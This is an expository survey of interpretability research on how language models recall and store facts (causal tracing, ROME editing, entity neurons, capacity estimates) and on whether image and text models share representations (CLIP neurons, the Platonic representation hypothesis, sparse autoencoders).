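Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed individual facts through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which is followed by "Apple". They found three steps:

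1. The model gathers information about the subject at the last token of its name, where the early MLP layers add many of its attributes.
2. Information about the relation, here "is owned by", moves to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads at the last token extract the requested attribute from the subject's vector.

For the first step, they converted the vector at the end of the subject's name into scores for every token in the vocabulary. In the later layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For Iron Man, these tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at this position reduced the share of such tokens by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

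To find the order of the other steps, they stopped the last token from attending to parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the probability of the answer most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it most in earlier layers, by 35% to 45%.

In 68.2% of prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token ranked the correct answer above every other token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the attention heads must select it rather than copy the top-ranked token.

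Attention heads also seem to store some facts. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% of those in GPT-J, a head's weights already linked the subject's name to the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) similarly describes recall as the sum of several independent mechanisms. The token scores give only an approximate reading of a model's intermediate layers, especially the early ones, but the blocking experiments don't depend on these scores.

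### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing to find the activations that matter most for a fact. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
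- In the restored run, they repeat the corruption but put back one saved activation vector, at one token and one layer.

If P is the probability of "Seattle", the effect of the restored vector is P(restored) − P(corrupted).

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the contributions of MLP layers at this token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had large effects, as expected so close to the output.

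Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when they process the last token of its name. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact. Tracing only shows which activations carry a fact, so they edited the weights of these layers to test whether the facts are stored there and could be changed.

### Rewriting an image generator

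The editing method came from work on images. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, edited networks that turn random numbers into realistic pictures of churches, faces or kitchens. They treated the weights of one convolutional layer as an associative memory, a matrix W that turns keys into values:

Wk ≈ v

A key is the list of features at one position in the picture, such as the top of a tower. Its value is the small pattern of features that the layer draws there. If all the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, one can build a memory without errors:

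W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying this matrix by k₁ gives v₁, because the dot product of k₁ with every other key is zero. A matrix with n columns can store at most n perpendicular keys. It can store more if the keys are not all perpendicular, but then it returns the values with some error.

Suppose we now want key k* to have a new value, v*, with as little change as possible to the other pairs. The best new matrix is

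Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the new value and the old one. C is the sum of kkᵀ over a large sample of keys, so it records which keys are common. Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector, which makes this a "rank-one" update.

In the church generator, Bau and colleagues used such an update to replace domes with pointed spires. It correctly changed 92% of dome pixels, compared with 41% when they finetuned all the weights. Another update replaced domes with trees growing out of the towers. It correctly changed 49% of dome pixels, compared with 10% for finetuning.

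The same generator sometimes produced watermarks, which it had learned from stock photographs. Of 1,000 pictures, 64 had a watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. A rank-one update removed them all. Switching off the 30 neurons most associated with watermarks left six at the bottom, and switching off 60 left four and began to distort the pictures. In this case, editing along one direction isolated the concept better than switching off neurons.

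A generator of kitchen images had learned to associate windows with bright reflections on tables. Another edit, which changed one layer along a single direction, reversed this association, so that adding windows made the reflections dimmer.

### ROME and a two-dimensional example

Meng and colleagues applied the same formula to language models in a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes W₂ in one MLP layer. The key is the whole vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several different texts placed before the name. This differs from the account in which each neuron has its own key.

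To change the Space Needle's stored location to Paris, the method first searches for an output vector, v*, that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP layer produced it at the end of the name. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes it as a tower. The formula then writes the new pair into W₂.

The update can also change the values of other subjects, as a small example shows. Let W and C both be the identity matrix. Suppose the Space Needle's key is (1, 0), its old value is (1, 0), and its new value is (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the update adds k₁ × (−1, 1) to the value of any key (k₁, k₂).

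| Key | Old value | New value | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1), an unrelated subject | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8), a similar subject | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | 0.6 |

The edit leaves the perpendicular key's value unchanged but shifts the overlapping key's value by 0.6 of the change. If the overlapping key stood for another Seattle landmark, the edit would also shift that landmark's stored location part of the way toward Paris.

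The matrix C helps to protect common keys. In the example, C is the identity because the sample contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. If the sample also contains (0.6, 0.8) three times, C⁻¹k* becomes (0.73, −0.36). The similar subject then shifts by only 0.21 of the change, but the unrelated subject now shifts by −0.49 of it. The formula minimizes the total error over the sample, but it can't protect every subject if their keys overlap.

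To test ROME, Meng and colleagues wrote thousands of false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. An edit succeeded if the model then gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. For similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer had to remain more probable than the new one.

| | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
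| Finetuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Finetuning with small changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only one of these methods whose edits carried over to paraphrases without doing much damage to facts about similar subjects. Its edits also changed what the model wrote about related matters. After an edit that made the physicist Pierre Curie's field medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The text was consistent with Curie's new profession, but the supporting details were made up.

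### Editing a fact away from where it seems to be

If tracing locates a fact, editing should work best at that location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. ROME could change many of them even though tracing seemed to place them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method normally edit.

In layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful when the tracing effect was stronger (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers, the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

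ROME's scores may have varied too little for tracing to predict the differences. Its average score was 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. However, the results were similar for other editing methods and other measures, such as success on paraphrases. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks that resemble tracing more closely, including erasing a fact and forcing the model to give the right answer when the subject is corrupted. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2% of the variation.

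Meng and colleagues found that edits generalised best when made in roughly the layers that tracing identified. They compared averages over many facts, and the agreement disappears for individual facts.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream, so the original fact may still be in the weights. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can store a fact, but not that that layer held the original fact. The edit is also recognisable in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of ROME's updates to identify the edited layer, and uses the changed weights to identify the edited relation.

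### What an edit leaves unchanged

ROME can change a model's stored location for the Space Needle to Paris, but the edit doesn't add the implication that Seattle has lost a landmark, which a person could infer. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Judging by ROME's formula, this is probably because the edit responds to activations at the end of the words "Space Needle", and a prompt about Seattle's landmarks doesn't contain those words.

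Questions that combine several facts present another difficulty. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues, found that models often fail to recall the relevant facts when they reason, and take shortcuts instead. If a model directly associates Dallas with Austin, editing it to place Dallas in another state may not change its answer about the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to Bau Lab's course page *Factual Association*, edits can also be incomplete or have unintended effects.

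These failures are evidence against the idea that a model stores each fact in a single place that it uses to answer every question about that fact. They don't show that facts are spread over many layers, since a model could store "Space Needle to Seattle" and "Seattle to Space Needle" in two small, separate places.

### An attempt to decode the lookup

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how MLP layers look up facts. As a simple case, they studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. The model could guess few of the answers from the names alone, so it must have memorised most of them.

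The way a language model recalls an athlete's sport can be approximated using only a few of its layers. The first two attention layers combine the athlete's first name and surname at the last token. Five MLP layers then convert the result into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. These layers alone gave the correct sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

What happens inside the five layers remained unclear. The accuracy of a probe for sport improved gradually through them. This ruled out the strict version of one hypothesis, that the first few layers give each full name a distinctive vector with no information about sport and the later ones look up the sport for that vector. If that were true, the probe would have done no better than guessing until the lookup began. The neurons that added the sport were already receiving information about the combination of first name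 and surname from earlier neurons. This counted against another hypothesis, that single neurons detect the two names together and directly add the sport.

After six to seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues considered their attempt to understand the lookup mostly a failure. They suspect there may be little to understand, because one athlete's sport gives almost no information about another's, and a network can memorise such a list without meaningful intermediate steps. They had also expected superposition to make the neurons hard to interpret. One weakness of the study is that it used only 1,500 facts, which is few compared with the about 50,000 neurons in the five layers. They recommend studying the vectors that the lookup produces and treating the lookup itself as a black box.

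### Single neurons or many layers

More recent results seem to conflict on how concentrated this knowledge is. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one person or place, whatever the prompt says about it. For 99% of the 200 well-known people and places they tested, the best candidate was in the first six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers.

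One neuron responded to Barack Obama. Multiplying its activation by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama from 1 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 is the level for an unfamiliar name. Recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Similar interventions had a selective effect for 131 of the 200 neurons.

Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X an average vector for people and places, and switched on one of these neurons. For questions the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was among its five most probable tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a neuron for someone or something else. The Obama neuron also responded to most misspellings of his name, and the Paris neuron responded to the city's name in other languages.

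This is good evidence that one neuron can give access to many facts about a person. However, multiplying an activation by −3 pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction, which does more than remove the activation. The researchers also chose the strength of the activation separately for each person or place. The effects were weaker in the other six models they tested, and most of the entities were famous.

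Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found that fact retrieval is much less concentrated in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they searched for a small set of layers that had to process Merkel's name for the model to answer "German". In the layers they skipped, they substituted activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer was still "German", the model didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

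Across 2,000 facts per model, the subject's vector was usually ready early, after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. This almost always took several layers, but the model could skip at least one layer along the way in 33% of cases in Llama and 79% in Qwen. When Hochman and colleagues extended the search into later layers, they found a different set of layers that also worked for about 80% of the facts in each model. It isn't clear whether the models normally use these alternatives, but their existence could help explain Hase's results, because an edit can succeed at any step the model needs, regardless of where the fact is stored.

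The two studies are easier to reconcile if one separates recognizing a subject from recalling facts about it. The neurons in Yona's study stand for a person or place, while the sets of layers in Hochman's study retrieve a particular attribute. One early neuron could identify Obama, and several later layers could then supply his birthplace or spouse. However, Hochman and colleagues could decode the subject's full name along only 13% of the main paths in Llama and 9% in Qwen, which fits this explanation less well. Either the models often retrieve facts without first forming a clear representation of the subject's identity, or the decoding method missed it.

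Where facts are stored also depends on the type of model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers are important for facts in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models rely more on attention. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined models that fill in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. Tracing again pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the end of the subject's name, and two other methods supported this. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that the audio encoder also contributes in models that take spoken questions. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found that one late MLP layer mostly strengthened or corrected predictions the model had already formed, rather than retrieving facts.

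### How much a model can store

Researchers measure storage capacity by training models on made-up facts, which a model can only know by memorising them. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes one such test, which uses biographies of invented people with random attributes. Each person's attributes, not counting the name, take about 47.6 bits to describe, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer.

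According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li used such tests to estimate that transformers can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model the size of GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, could hold the details of about 63 million invented people. The estimate assumes that each fact appears often enough in training. When facts appeared 100 times instead of 1,000, Allen-Zhu and Li found only 1 bit per parameter, according to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026). Storing each weight in 8 bits hardly reduced capacity, but storing it in 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

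Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. They used random data with no patterns to learn, so their figure measures memorisation in general, not knowledge that a model can use to answer questions. As the amount of training data increased, models memorised until they were full, then memorised less and began to generalise.

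Capacity estimates suggest that facts share weights, though they don't show where individual facts are stored. Specifying one city out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, which five parameters can store at 2 bits each. To edit one fact in GPT-2 XL, ROME slightly changes a matrix of over 10 million parameters. Training must therefore store facts much more compactly than ROME does, presumably by having each weight contribute to many facts.

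This kind of storage can also be built by hand. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) construct MLP layers that hold chosen facts without any training. The related paper *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) notes that the number of facts trained models store grows with their size as fast as theory allows. A hand-built layer shows one way to reach high capacity, but trained models may do it differently, and Dugan and colleagues call the mechanisms in trained models unclear.

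### What an image classifier's weights store

An image classifier also stores knowledge in its weights, but it is trained only to name what is in a picture. In InceptionV1, about a million weights in the last layer link features to labels. Weights in earlier layers store how things look, such as the arrangement of windows and wheels on a car, but the classifier cannot answer a question about where a car's wheels are.

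An image classifier's weights also contain associations that go beyond the object itself, such as between noodles and woks. Researchers can edit these associations much as they edit facts in a language model. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) adapts the method of Bau and colleagues to classifiers. In one example, researchers tested an edit by checking whether the network got better at recognising other vehicles with wooden wheels.

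The same person appears in sentences about birthplaces, jobs and spouses, so a language model has to store many attributes for one name and retrieve the one relevant to the sentence. An image classifier never has to select among several facts about the same dog. This difference would explain why recall in language models has a separate extraction step, which InceptionV1 doesn't need.

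## The same concept in image models and text models

The dog-head neuron in InceptionV1 and the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku come from networks that differ in at least five ways. Llama 3.1 8B can serve as the example language model here because its size is public.

| | InceptionV1 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Grids of pixels | Sequences of tokens |
| Architecture | Convolutional network | Transformer |
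| Training objective | Choose one of 1,000 labels | Predict the next token |
| Size | About 7 million weights | About 8 billion weights |
| Usual tools | Single neurons, feature visualisation | Probes, sparse autoencoders |

Any of the five factors could make one network look concrete and the other abstract. Several studies hold some of these factors fixed, which helps narrow down the cause.

### A convolutional network trained on captions

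CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, learns from images paired with captions. An image encoder turns each image into a vector x, and a text encoder turns each caption into a vector y. For a batch of pairs, training tries to make each image pick out its own caption. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the probability that image i assigns to its caption is

P(caption i | image i) = exp(xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ)

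and training raises it, along with the matching probability for picking an image given a caption. InceptionV1's labels name only kinds of object. A caption can also name a person, a place, a film or a mood, so CLIP's image encoder has a reason to represent these too.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines single neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP. Neuron 244 in the second-to-last layer responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of the character, and to images of the written word "spider". The paper compares it with a person-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, which responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

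OpenAI's researchers likened the CLIP neuron to cells that neuroscientists had found in the human brain using electrodes. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry (including some of her in costume), sketches of her, and her written name. According to OpenAI, the cell did not respond to other names. CLIP has no exact counterpart to the famous "Jennifer Aniston" cell, but its neuron for the television series *Friends* activates for her.

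Neuron 244 and the human cell are alike in what activates them, but less alike than the name "Spider-Man neuron" suggests. Neuron 244 also responds to real spiders, which share little with a man in a red and blue suit apart from the word "spider" and a few decorative motifs. The human cell was described as representing one person.

CLIP's ability to read also causes mistakes. When OpenAI's researchers stuck a label saying "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod. CLIP treats a picture of an object and the object's written name as evidence for the same concept, so it can't always tell them apart.

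This comparison keeps the input, the general architecture and the tool roughly the same. It shows that a unit can respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing even when its network takes no text as input, isn't a transformer and is studied without a sparse autoencoder. The difference may come from the training objective, which is the obvious explanation, or from the training images. CLIP's images come from the web and include comics, logos and posters, while ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of objects. A classifier that has seen few drawings might not respond to drawn faces, whatever its labels are.

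### Features that captions add

*Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) compared 21 encoders, nearly all of them ordinary transformers, using the same kind of sparse autoencoder for each. The encoders had been trained on images, text, or pairs of the two. The main test gave image encoders about 118,000 photographs from the COCO dataset and gave text encoders the photographs' human-written captions.

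For each feature i of model A, they searched model B for the feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly across the image-caption pairs. They then averaged these correlations, ρᵢ, giving more weight to features with a larger total activation, Sᵢ:

shared(A → B) = Σᵢ Sᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ Sᵢ

The table gives the averages for ten large encoders.

| | Image to image | Text to text | Image to text | Text to image |
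|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.463 | 0.367 | 0.204 | 0.168 |
| Last layer only | 0.265 | 0.249 | 0.213 | 0.173 |

Across all layers, two image encoders have much more in common than an image encoder and a text encoder do, but in the last layer the difference is small. Early features such as edges have no counterpart in a caption, so most of what the two kinds of encoder share is at the end of the network. Size probably doesn't explain these results, at least between roughly 90 and 350 million parameters, because smaller versions of the encoders gave almost the same ones. The captions mattered more, since the last-layer scores between images and text fell to about 0.12 with captions scraped from the web.

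Cornet and colleagues then looked for features of CLIP's image encoder that other models trained on image-text pairs share, but that three purely visual models lack. Among the top 1% of CLIP's 8,192 features, one responds to elephants, zebras and giraffes, and another to pasta, lasagne and pizza. Features for zebras alone or pizza alone were not in the top 1%. Others respond to trains of every type, to various bathroom fixtures, or to cats and dogs doing something odd, such as wearing a tie. One responds to horses, skis, bicycles, surfboards and jet skis, which look very different, but English uses the verb "ride" for all of them.

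This is the clearest evidence that captions shift an image model from representing objects towards representing ideas. The visual models may well detect zebras and giraffes separately, but they apparently have no single feature that groups them as African animals.

To check whether the grouping comes from language, Cornet and colleagues repeated the search with two text encoders, BERT and DeBERTa, in place of the other image-text models. The top 1% again included rooms of the house, types of vehicle and oddly behaved pets, and 16 of its 81 features had also been in the top 1% of the first search. Two random lists of that length would share about one feature. But both searches penalise features that the visual models have, so some overlap is likely even if language plays no part. The researchers also named the groups by looking at the most activating images, which tends to make features seem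 more consistent than they are.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Models trained on separate data may also come to resemble one another. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on one shared representation, a statistical model of the world that produced their data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and a larger model is supposed to come closer to representing the world that produced them.

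An image model's vectors and a language model's vectors have different dimensions, so one can't simply subtract one from the other. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. They give the image model a set of images and the language model the matching captions. For each item i, they list the k closest images according to the first model, N_image(i), and the k closest captions according to the second, N_text(i). The score is the average share of items on both lists:

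score = average of |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

Suppose k is 2, and the images closest to an image of a beagle show a poodle and a wolf, while the captions closest to the beagle's caption describe the poodle and a dog lead. The lists share one of their two items, so the beagle scores 0.5.

The main experiment used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and k = 10. The highest scores were around 0.16, so on average fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

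They put more weight on the trend. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores, and so did better image models. Among 78 image models compared only with each other, those that could do more visual tasks were also more alike.

CLIP's image encoders matched language models better than purely visual models did, but the match weakened after further training on ImageNet labels. This drop is a useful control because the architecture and size stay the same and the further training starts from CLIP's weights. Training on object labels reduced the similarity to language models that training on captions had produced.

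Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Some models learn by telling apart things that occur together and things that don't. Up to a constant, the dot product of two vectors in such a model approaches

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If skis and snow each appear in 5% of scenes, and both appear in 2%, they appear together 0.02/0.0025 = 8 times as often as they would if they were independent. The logarithm of this ratio is about 2.1. If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one description, the pictures would occur together as often as the descriptions, and image models and text models would end up with the same similarities. This resembles Karkada's explanation of why the months form a circle, except that it concerns events in the world rather than words on a page.

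They acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic, since no description conveys everything about watching a total eclipse and no picture can express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect agreement to be limited by how much information a picture and its caption share. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did raise the scores.

### Re-tests of the measure

Later studies dispute how much of this agreement is real. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two reasons larger models can appear more alike even when their representations are not. With only 1,024 samples, some similarity measures give unrelated vectors a positive score, which rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high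 score by chance.

Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each image has the wrong one, and repeat the whole analysis hundreds of times. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

With invented numbers, a score of 0.5 looks impressive, but if shuffled captions can reach 0.4, only 0.17 remains.

After this correction, much of the trend disappeared for measures that compare the arrangement of all the items. For one common measure, the correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the neighbour score it stayed at about 0.85. But models that agreed on which items were neighbours did not agree on how far apart they were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to 204 pairs of models, using measures that also take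 distance into account. Its subtitle, "Structure over Geometry", suggests a similar conclusion. The difference between neighbours and distances matters for the theory because the idealised argument predicts that both will match, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question whether image and language models agree even on nearest neighbours. Among only 1,024 items, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, so both models will select it. In a larger collection, the models may select different but reasonable matches, such as a car in the same pose for the image model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

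The score for one pair of models, DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Two image models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the test isn't impossibly strict. When k grew with the collection, to 1% of its size, agreement between image and language models was stable. The two kinds of model therefore group items in similar broad ways but differ in which items they place closest together within those groups.

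Better captions did not remove the disagreement between image and text models. Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs and compared the models' full lists of distances between items. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words, when it was 51–58% of the level between two image models. Within single classes, the figure was 77–85%. This does not fit well with their conclusion that the models share coarse structure and differ in the fine detail, because the models seem to differ at more than one scale.

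They also tested 55 language models and found that the most recent ones no longer became more similar to DINOv2 as their scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rose. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) traced part of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are short and often describe little of the picture. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3 and measured the language models' ability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation between MMLU scores and similarity to DINOv3 was 0.46 on the Wikipedia images and 0.66 on a set with careful descriptions. It was still 0.59 after another model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning did not correlate significantly with similarity to DINOv3, perhaps because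 arithmetic has little to do with how things look.

With good captions, separately trained image and text models scored above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Their score was also higher than the one between CLIP's two encoders. Agreement was strongest in later layers, but never in the last one, and about 100 of the language models' thousands of dimensions captured most of it. But Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pairs at a time, so their scores still measure agreement on coarse groups, which Koepke and colleagues accept.

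In these comparisons both models are usually transformers, and the researchers search every layer for the best match, so the remaining difference between the models' representations can't come from convolution or from comparing mismatched layers. It could come from the input, which is images for one model and text for the other, or from the training objective, since DINOv2 doesn't learn by predicting the next token.

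*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives some evidence that the training objective matters. It proves that models trained on pairs of observations of the same state of the world should learn the same representation up to a rotation, even from different kinds of data. In its experiments, a text encoder with 109 million parameters agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did. The encoder and the language models all read text, so the type of input can't explain the difference. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models also agree approximately up to a rotation. This seems to conflict with Gröger's result, because a rotation preserves every distance, although the title indicates that the comparison uses a different space from the ordinary activations.

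### One concept, two directions

A model such as CLIP allows a closer comparison because its two encoders share an objective and output vectors in the same space, so researchers can apply one dictionary to both. But joint training doesn't guarantee that the features match. Cornet and colleagues found less sharing between the two encoders of SigLIP2, a strong image-text model, than between DINOv2 and BERT, which were trained separately.

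Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on the output vectors of four image-text models. They gave each dictionary entry a modality score, where the activations are averages over images and over captions:

modality score = image activation / (image activation + text activation)

An entry that responds equally to images and text scores 0.5. Almost all entries scored close to 0 or 1, so an entry for dogs in photographs stays inactive when a caption mentions a dog.

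This was not because the entries merely recorded whether the input was an image or a text, since many had directions nearly perpendicular to those that separate images from captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of entries that belong together, using a "bridge score". The score multiplies how strongly an image entry and a text entry are active for matching images and captions by the cosine of the angle between the two entries' directions. Pairs with high scores connect the two halves of the space.

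The common entries were also fairly consistent across training runs. In five runs on SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 entries accounted for about 99% of all activation, and matched entries in this group had an average similarity of 0.92. The average across all entries was only 0.16, mostly because the runs disagreed on entries that were hardly ever used.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the split. They trained one dictionary on images and another on captions, then matched entries that were active for the same image-caption pairs. An image entry and a text entry for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 but a cosine similarity of only 0.58. In all four models tested, even matched entries with correlations above 0.8 usually pointed in somewhat different directions.

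A two-dimensional example shows why a shared dictionary would then have separate entries for the image and text directions. The first coordinate stands for "baseball" and the second for the difference between images and text, with the image direction at (1, 0.5) and the text direction at (1, −0.5). The cosine between them is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. A single entry halfway between them, at (1, 0), reproduces only the first coordinate, so it loses 0.25 of each direction's squared length of 1.25, or 20%. In general, the loss is (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is the cosine. Two entries can reproduce both directions exactly, so an autoencoder with spare entries will use two.

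Lee and colleagues used the matched pairs to find captions and images. Using only the entries' activations, they found the right caption for an image on the first try 16% of the time with the two dictionaries linked by correlation, compared with 6% for a shared dictionary. They could also pick an entry for an object using captions alone, add the matching image direction to a picture's vector, and retrieve pictures that contain the object.

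In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained the autoencoder with a small added reward for using the same entries for an image and its caption. In the resulting dictionaries, the entries that were active for both images and text accounted for the entire connection between the two. Removing all the entries that were active for only one closed the gap between the image and text vectors without making the model worse at matching them.

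They also tested artificial data for which they knew the true pattern of activations. When each shared concept had exactly the same direction in both kinds of data, an ordinary autoencoder matched that pattern only 29% of the time, and the version with the reward matched it 52% of the time. When the directions differed, both versions matched it 82% of the time. An ordinary dictionary can therefore split a concept into separate entries even when the model represents it with a single direction, so the one-sided entries are weaker evidence about CLIP than they first seem.

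The disagreement turns partly on what an image and its caption have in common. Lee and colleagues assume that both contain the same concepts in the same amounts, zᵢ, with directions φᵢ for images and ψᵢ for text. The average image vector then differs from the average text vector by

Σᵢ average(zᵢ) × (φᵢ − ψᵢ)

In real models the two averages are far apart. This would mean that at least some directions differ, unless images also contain things that captions never mention, such as blur or cropping, which could produce the gap on their own. Dhimoïla and colleagues' model allows for such things and seems more realistic. The angles Lee measured are separate evidence that directions differ, but the method may account for part of them, since two dictionaries trained on identical data also disagree. Comparing two image dictionaries in the same way would show how much the method contributes.

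The model represents baseball similarly enough in a photograph and in a caption to match the two. Even with a shared objective, part of the representation still depends on the type of input, and the size of that part depends on the dictionary.

### Visual concepts learned from text

Researchers can also test whether a language model given only text represents how things look. Colour is a good test because it is purely visual. Huh and colleagues describe work by Abdou and colleagues, who found that the distances between colour words in language models resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. The resemblance was closer in larger models. Huh and colleagues reproduced the result, and got roughly the same arrangement of colours by counting how often colours occur near each other in photographs.

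Sharma and colleagues studied language models trained only on text. They had the models write code that draws pictures, then trained an image network on only those pictures. The network learned decent visual representations, so the models' training text must have contained a good deal of information about shapes and scenes.

Neither result shows which features a model uses for this. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the features active in Claude models as they processed faces made of text. Some were ASCII art, which arranges characters into a picture, and others were SVG code, which describes a drawing as a list of shapes with coordinates. The researchers removed any comments that revealed the subject. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one dictionary entry was active for the eyes in both kinds of face and for descriptions of eyes in several languages.

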